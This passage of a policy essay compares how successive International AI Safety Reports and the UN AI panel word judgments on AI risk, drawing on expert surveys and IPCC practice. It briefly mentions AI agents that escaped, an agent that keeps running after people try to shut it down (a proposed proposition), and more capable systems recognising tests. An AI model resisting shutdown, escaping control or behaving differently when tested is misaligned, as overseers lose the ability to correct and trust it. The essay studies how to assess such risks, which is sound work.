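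Some of the softening can't be due to new evidence or a new team. A caption in the second Key Update describes current techniques as "all flawed". In the 2026 report, published ten weeks later under the same lead writers, the caption to a similar diagram says that they "have flaws". The AI companies that reviewed the drafts probably aren't the reason either, since they also reviewed the 2025 report, whose summary said that there were no guarantees.

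Most of the change probably reflects a different choice of question. The 2024 heading was about whether anyone can guarantee that safeguards work, while the 2026 heading was about whether they are improving, which they can do without such a guarantee. The second Key Update came closest to covering both questions. Its conclusion reported "significant disagreement" about whether current approaches are appropriate or sufficient, and attributed the uncertainty to a lack of shared ways to measure how well safeguards perform.

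In July 2026 Bengio, as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users, Xinhua reported. This is narrower than the 2024 finding, which covered harm of any size, and it concerns more capable future systems. Because Bengio also chaired the 2024 report, his statement shows only that the improvements described in February had not changed his mind about the larger problem.

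The statement is also hard to dispute if taken literally, because no science can guarantee that a bridge will never collapse. But engineers can estimate how unlikely a collapse is and defend that estimate to a regulator. To agree that an AI system is safe, experts would need a comparable estimate, and a falling rate of successful attacks doesn't provide one.

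## Whether the series could become a cumulative record

A cumulative record shows readers which judgments have become firmer, which have weakened and which have not changed. The table compares what the three editions of the International AI Safety Report said about the five cases, drawing mostly on their summaries. Biological weapons and cyberattacks have separate rows because the wording on them changed in different ways.

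| Case | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change in wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | "From slow to extremely rapid" | A plateau, the current pace or dramatic acceleration | Held, with a slightly wider range |
| Loss of control | "Broad consensus" that current systems lack the capabilities | The same | They lack the capabilities "but they are improving" | Held, but no longer attributed to experts |
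| Biological weapons | "No strong evidence" that current systems pose this risk | One company raised its rating from "low" to "medium" | Several companies could not exclude help to novices | Changed the question |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers "might" use AI | State-sponsored groups were "actively exploring" it | Criminal and state-linked groups were "actively using" it | Strengthened |
| Jobs | "Many economists" expect that new jobs could offset losses | The same | Economists "disagree" | Weakened |
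| Safeguards | No method gives "strong assurances or guarantees" | "Nascent, but progress is possible" | "Improving", with "significant limitations" | Changed the question |

In the table, only the judgment on cyberattacks clearly became firmer because of evidence. The evidence on biological weapons also grew, but the sentence about them changed from describing a lack of proof of danger in 2024 to describing a lack of proof of safety in 2026. The new writers mostly moved an old disagreement about jobs from the chapter into the summary.

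Comparing editions that shared their writers helps separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of new writers. Everyone in the interim report's writing group stayed for the 2025 report, so new people probably don't explain the changes between those two. The 2025 report expressed more concern about both kinds of attack, but the wording on pace and loss of control hardly changed. Most of the other changes came in 2026, when a mostly new team took over, the scope narrowed and the word "consensus" disappeared from the summary. Readers can't tell how much each of these contributed because they happened at the same time.

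Wording can also hold while the evidence moves a long way, as it did on the pace of progress.

### What surveys of experts add

A survey can show whether opinion has changed, regardless of how a writer describes it. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 people answered the last survey. Their combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The 2022 forecast had put that date at 2060, so the date moved 13 years earlier shortly before the series began. A reader could not learn this from the phrase "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly".

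Answers to these surveys depend heavily on how the questions are worded. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation, instead of doing every task, the date was 2116. They also asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. Other respondents gave a median of 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. If a survey changed its questions from year to year, its results could show a trend even if experts' opinions stayed the same.

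The Forecasting Research Institute reduces this problem by surveying the same people again. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes computer scientists, people from AI companies, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. On the question's scale, level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity, and level 9 is comparable to agriculture.

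Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. But the share of experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. This is some of the best evidence that agreement about AI's future has grown, though it comes from one rather coarse question, and the survey closed before the summer's incidents with escaped agents.

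The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined this as commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. The date of 2050 sounds more definite than it is, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Combining the two medians gives a chance by 2050 of roughly

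0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The closeness of 2050 to the 2047 in Grace's last survey doesn't show that opinion stood still, because the two surveys asked different people about different milestones. Grace asked about every task, including physical ones, so the institute's milestone should be easier to reach.

The surveys can also show why experts are uncertain. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each expert's own uncertainty accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half. For a yes-or-no question on which an expert gives a probability *p*, the calculation is

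total variance = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p* between experts

Suppose half the experts say 85% and the other half say 15%. The total is 0.25, of which 0.1275 is the experts' own uncertainty and 0.1225 is disagreement. If everyone said 50%, the total would still be 0.25, but none of it would be disagreement. The series often uses the word "uncertain", which describes both groups equally well. A minister would want to know which group the word referred to, because the first might have something to debate, while the second needs more data.

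Surveys measure opinion, though, and experts can be slow to update theirs. The median expert in 2026 expected that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours.

### How far the series already is one

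The IPCC reports return to the same proposition, rate it on a fixed scale, document how authors reached each judgment, and explain what changed since the previous report. The International AI Safety Reports don't use a fixed scale, but they do each of the other three in part.

The series' best example of a recurring proposition is the claim that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. This claim appears in all three summaries, though "current systems" means different systems each time. In the other cases, usually only the topic recurs.

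In the interim report's introduction, Bengio wrote that because a consensus on the risks was "still being forged", in many cases the report did not put forward confident views. This was candid, but readers had to guess which cases these were. The report could have marked them with a confidence scale.

The series does better on traceability. Each edition has hundreds of references, with an asterisk on those that come mainly from AI companies, and the 2026 edition lists evidence gaps in each section. Readers can find the studies behind a claim, but not how the writers weighed them or how many writers, if any, objected.

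In 2026, Bengio and colleagues also added an update to every section on new studies and events since the previous edition. These updates don't explain changes in the writers' own judgments, such as why their estimate of the chance of loss of control went from "low" in 2024 to "modest" in 2025. The IPCC did explain such a change in 2021, when it raised its estimate of past warming.

### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

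The law firm Gilbert + Tobin described the interim report as an "apparent attempt to emulate" the IPCC. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative were unsure that one body could fill that role. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which followed a workshop in July 2024, argued that the aims of such an assessment conflict. Governments are more likely to accept a report they helped to write, but involving them makes it slower. A broad report interests more countries but also gives them more to disagree about.

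They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce the first every few years. It would cover the benefits of AI as well as the risks, and governments would help write it, as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce the second at least once a year. It would cover only the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. It would follow on from Bengio's report, with a permanent home and long-term funding.

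Each possible host had a drawback. The OECD has long experience with annual technical reports, but China isn't a member. The network of national AI safety institutes had the expertise but included few countries. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, is more inclusive but often has to raise money project by project. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a post on the OECD's own AI site, called the plan "the beginnings of a solution".

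Some of the people behind the plan worked on the series they wanted to keep. Kwan Yee Ng was in its writing group, and Claire Dennis is listed among the 2025 report's secretariat staff. Their involvement doesn't make them wrong, and they also criticised the series for covering only risks and involving only a few dozen mostly rich countries.

Pouget and colleagues also looked at two alternatives to the IPCC. The UN's platform on biodiversity forms working groups as it needs them and accepts sources that haven't been peer-reviewed, which makes it more flexible but less consistent. Governments supply data to the UN's committee on atomic radiation and review its drafts, but don't approve them. The AI series already works much like this committee. Pouget and colleagues thought the committee's model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic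 benefits and safety standards.

### Four objections

AI changes faster than reports on it can be written. An IPCC assessment takes years, and both full editions of the AI report were partly out of date on the day they came out. But a cumulative record could consist of ten fixed sentences, reviewed every three months, with the long report giving the reasons behind them. The institute already surveys its panel about once a month. Some lag would remain, as the Mythos result shows, but a date next to each judgment would let readers see how old it is.

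The second objection is harder to answer, because the thing under study keeps changing. The IPCC assesses the same planet in every report, but a finding about GPT-4 may not hold for GPT-6. The influenza virus also changes every year, so researchers measure each year how well the current vaccine works. Writers on AI could do the same if they defined each proposition by a test rather than by a model. They would also have to repeat the test on at least one old model, because any change in that model's score would come from the test or the testers rather than the technology.

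Companies hold much of the evidence. The UN panel notes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries, which could collect companies' data, remove commercial secrets and pass on the rest. The UK's AI Security Institute already does something like this when it tests unreleased models. Where only the developer has seen the data, the writers could lower their confidence by a level and say so. This would also give companies a reason to share more evidence, at least when it favours them.

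Government approval could slow the text or dilute it. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has been too optimistic about climate impacts for the sake of compromise. A cumulative record doesn't need such approval, because scientists can keep a fixed scale and explain their changes without it. But a government that has approved a sentence word by word finds it awkward to dispute that sentence later. The series lacks this commitment from governments, and the United States could decline to back the 2026 report. As a compromise, governments could approve the questions and leave the answers to the writers. A government that disliked an answer then couldn't complain that the question was unfair.

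### Agreement that something will be safe

Even if the series overcame all these problems, a deeper difference from the IPCC would remain. The IPCC became more certain that a harm was already happening as each decade added measurements of the same climate. With AI, many people now want scientists to agree that a system nobody has built yet will be safe.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bengio signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are senior advisers to the 2026 report.

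The condition reverses the usual effect of disagreement. In climate policy, governments that wanted to wait could cite scientists' doubts. Under the Statement, doubt keeps the ban in place, so those who want to go ahead would need a consensus.

Testing existing systems can't supply enough evidence for that. Suppose tests make experts 99% sure that today's systems are safe, and they think there is a 70% chance that the result carries over to a much more capable system. If it doesn't carry over, they have no idea and put the chance at 50%. Their confidence in the new system is then

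0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 84%

If the tests were perfect, the figure would rise only to 85%. More tests of the old systems would add almost nothing. To become more confident, the experts would need a reason to believe that the results carry over to newer systems, and this is where knowledge about AI is weakest. A more capable system may also be better at recognising tests.

To show that the condition was met, a report would first have to describe the system, including how its developers would train it, what it could access and which safeguards it would have. "Superintelligence is safe" is too vague to agree on, because one design could be safe and another not. The report would also need a definition of failure and a limit on its probability, like the limits nuclear regulators have set on the probability of a radiation release.

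The main part would be an argument that the evidence supports that limit, including why results from weaker systems should apply. People who don't work for the developer would need enough access to check the argument. The report would also have to state what later finding would end the agreement. No edition of the series has contained anything like this. Its "broad consensus" on loss of control was about the systems of the day, and it rested on those systems lacking abilities that a superintelligence would by definition have.

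Finally, the report would have to show that experts agree, and a headcount isn't enough. Suppose 95% of experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other 5% put it at 50%. Most people would call this a broad consensus. The average estimate, however, is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 2.6%

which is 26 times the majority's figure. Whether to go ahead would depend almost entirely on whether the 5% had good reasons, so the report would have to give those reasons in full.

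Critics of the Statement can reply that nobody could ever meet this standard, because the best evidence about a system comes from building it, so a temporary ban would become permanent. Supporters could answer that developers might move in small steps and show at each one that they had predicted the next system correctly. A record of correct predictions would be a reason to believe that results from one system carry over to the next. This is probably the best available answer, but it works only if each step is small, and somebody would have to decide how close to superintelligence developers could come before the ban applied.

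It would also matter who decided whether there was a consensus. If Bengio's team reported that there wasn't one, people who wanted the ban lifted would point out that he had signed the Statement. A poll by an outside organisation would be harder to dismiss.

### The UN panel

The United Nations now has its own scientific body on AI. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) traces it to an advisory group that the secretary-general set up in 2023. Governments accepted the idea in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 and, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain, created the panel in August 2025. Its 40 members, including two from the United States and two from China, serve as individuals, not government representatives. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

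The UN panel released its first report, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The report covers a much wider range of topics than Bengio's series, including health, farming, languages, children's rights and democracy. It leaves out military AI because the resolution that created the panel excludes it.

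The panel's mandate includes documenting where scientists agree and disagree, but its report has no published scale of confidence. For instance, the report states that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without indicating how likely this is. It also lists possible trajectories for AI, including a long-term one with self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology", but gives no date or probability for that one.

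A list near the end is more useful. It covers areas in which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", such as AI's effect on jobs, whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy, and how far AI helps people outside governments to misuse biology. If the panel updates the list every year, readers will be able to see which areas have been removed.

The report also shows signs of haste. Its summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the corresponding chapter gives the year as 1940 and specifies that the figure is for the United States. The report also says it will not prescribe policy, yet one chapter names "the most urgent governance shift required".

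The report and the UN panel complement each other in scope. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition partly because the panel would cover the wider effects of AI. But the two are very similar in form. Both rely on independent scientists, plan to report every year, and don't need governments to approve the text. Pouget and colleagues had warned against this similarity, because a UN report led by scientists could lose its focus on risk without gaining the authority of government involvement. The two will also compete for experts' time and ministers' attention.

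The panel doesn't continue the series' record either, because it doesn't return to the same propositions. The series judged, for example, that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. The panel writes that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions. It doesn't repeat the earlier judgment, so a reader can't tell whether the panel rejects it or just chose another subject.

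Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. At least five of the panel's 40 members, including Bengio, have worked on the AI Safety Reports, and the UN report cites the 2026 edition for the evidence dilemma and several other points. Although Bengio's two positions make it easier to divide the work, they also make it harder to use either report to check the other. A different chair for one of them would make the reports more independent, though few people could attract as many prominent scientists.

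The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence plans short briefs on urgent subjects and an annual report in time for the second UN meeting on AI governance, in New York in May 2027. It could also become the permanent host that the British government is still seeking for the series. Pouget and colleagues advised against moving the series to the UN because the UN lacks the technical staff of the UK institute. The panel and the series could stay separate and still agree on a scale and a few propositions to share.

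### What would have to change

The first step would be to choose propositions and keep them. One for each topic would be enough to start with, such as these:

| Topic | Proposition for every edition |
|---|---|
| Pace of progress | AI agents can complete most professional projects that take a person a month |
| Loss of control | An AI agent has kept operating for a week after people tried to shut it down |
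| Biological weapons | AI at least doubles novices' success rate on a fixed set of harmless laboratory tasks |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers exploit a larger share of new flaws before owners patch them than a year earlier |
| Jobs | AI has reduced total employment in a large economy by more than 1% |
| Safeguards | Expert attackers with 50 attempts can get past the safeguards of every leading model |

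These propositions are narrower than the questions ministers want answered, and some would soon be out of date. If AI agents could do month-long projects by 2028, the first proposition would have nothing left to measure. The writers would then have to retire it openly and explain what replaced it. They would also lose some freedom, because they would have to revisit a dull proposition even in a year when something else was more exciting.

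A defined scale would be easy to adopt, because the writers could borrow the IPCC's and print the numbers next to the words. Under the IPCC's rules, authors give a probability only when they have high confidence in the basis for it, so many judgments about AI would have none. Those gaps would show readers where the writers lacked that confidence. The main drawback is the time thirty writers would spend arguing over whether a claim was "likely" or "very likely". Readers might also trust a number more than the evidence deserved.

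Polling the contributors would let the report give a figure where it now says "some experts". Before drafting begins, the secretariat could send the propositions to all hundred or so contributors, ask them to assign each a probability, and publish the spread of answers without names. Asking before the discussions would limit the pressure to conform. Anonymity matters because some government nominees are officials who might otherwise give their government's view or not answer.

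The Chair chooses the writers and senior advisers, so such a poll would show what the contributors think, not what the field thinks. The Forecasting Research Institute could put the same questions to its own panel, and a large difference between the two sets of answers would suggest that the choice of contributors mattered. Good questions are also hard to write. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a question that used a "third-person" format, in which people predict what others will say. This format can encourage honest answers, but the results are easy to misread. A published poll could also embarrass the series by revealing that its contributors were split on a sentence that sounded settled.

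The last change is a log of revisions. For each proposition, it would give the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change (new evidence, a better method, a narrower scope or clearer English). This would take an editor a few weeks per edition. It would also give critics a list of every judgment the writers had reversed, but critics look for such changes anyway. The IPCC had a much harder time in 1996, when Frederick Seitz found unexplained edits to a chapter. The log is probably the best place to start, because it requires no new data or government agreement, and those who worked on the first three editions can still remember why they changed the wording.
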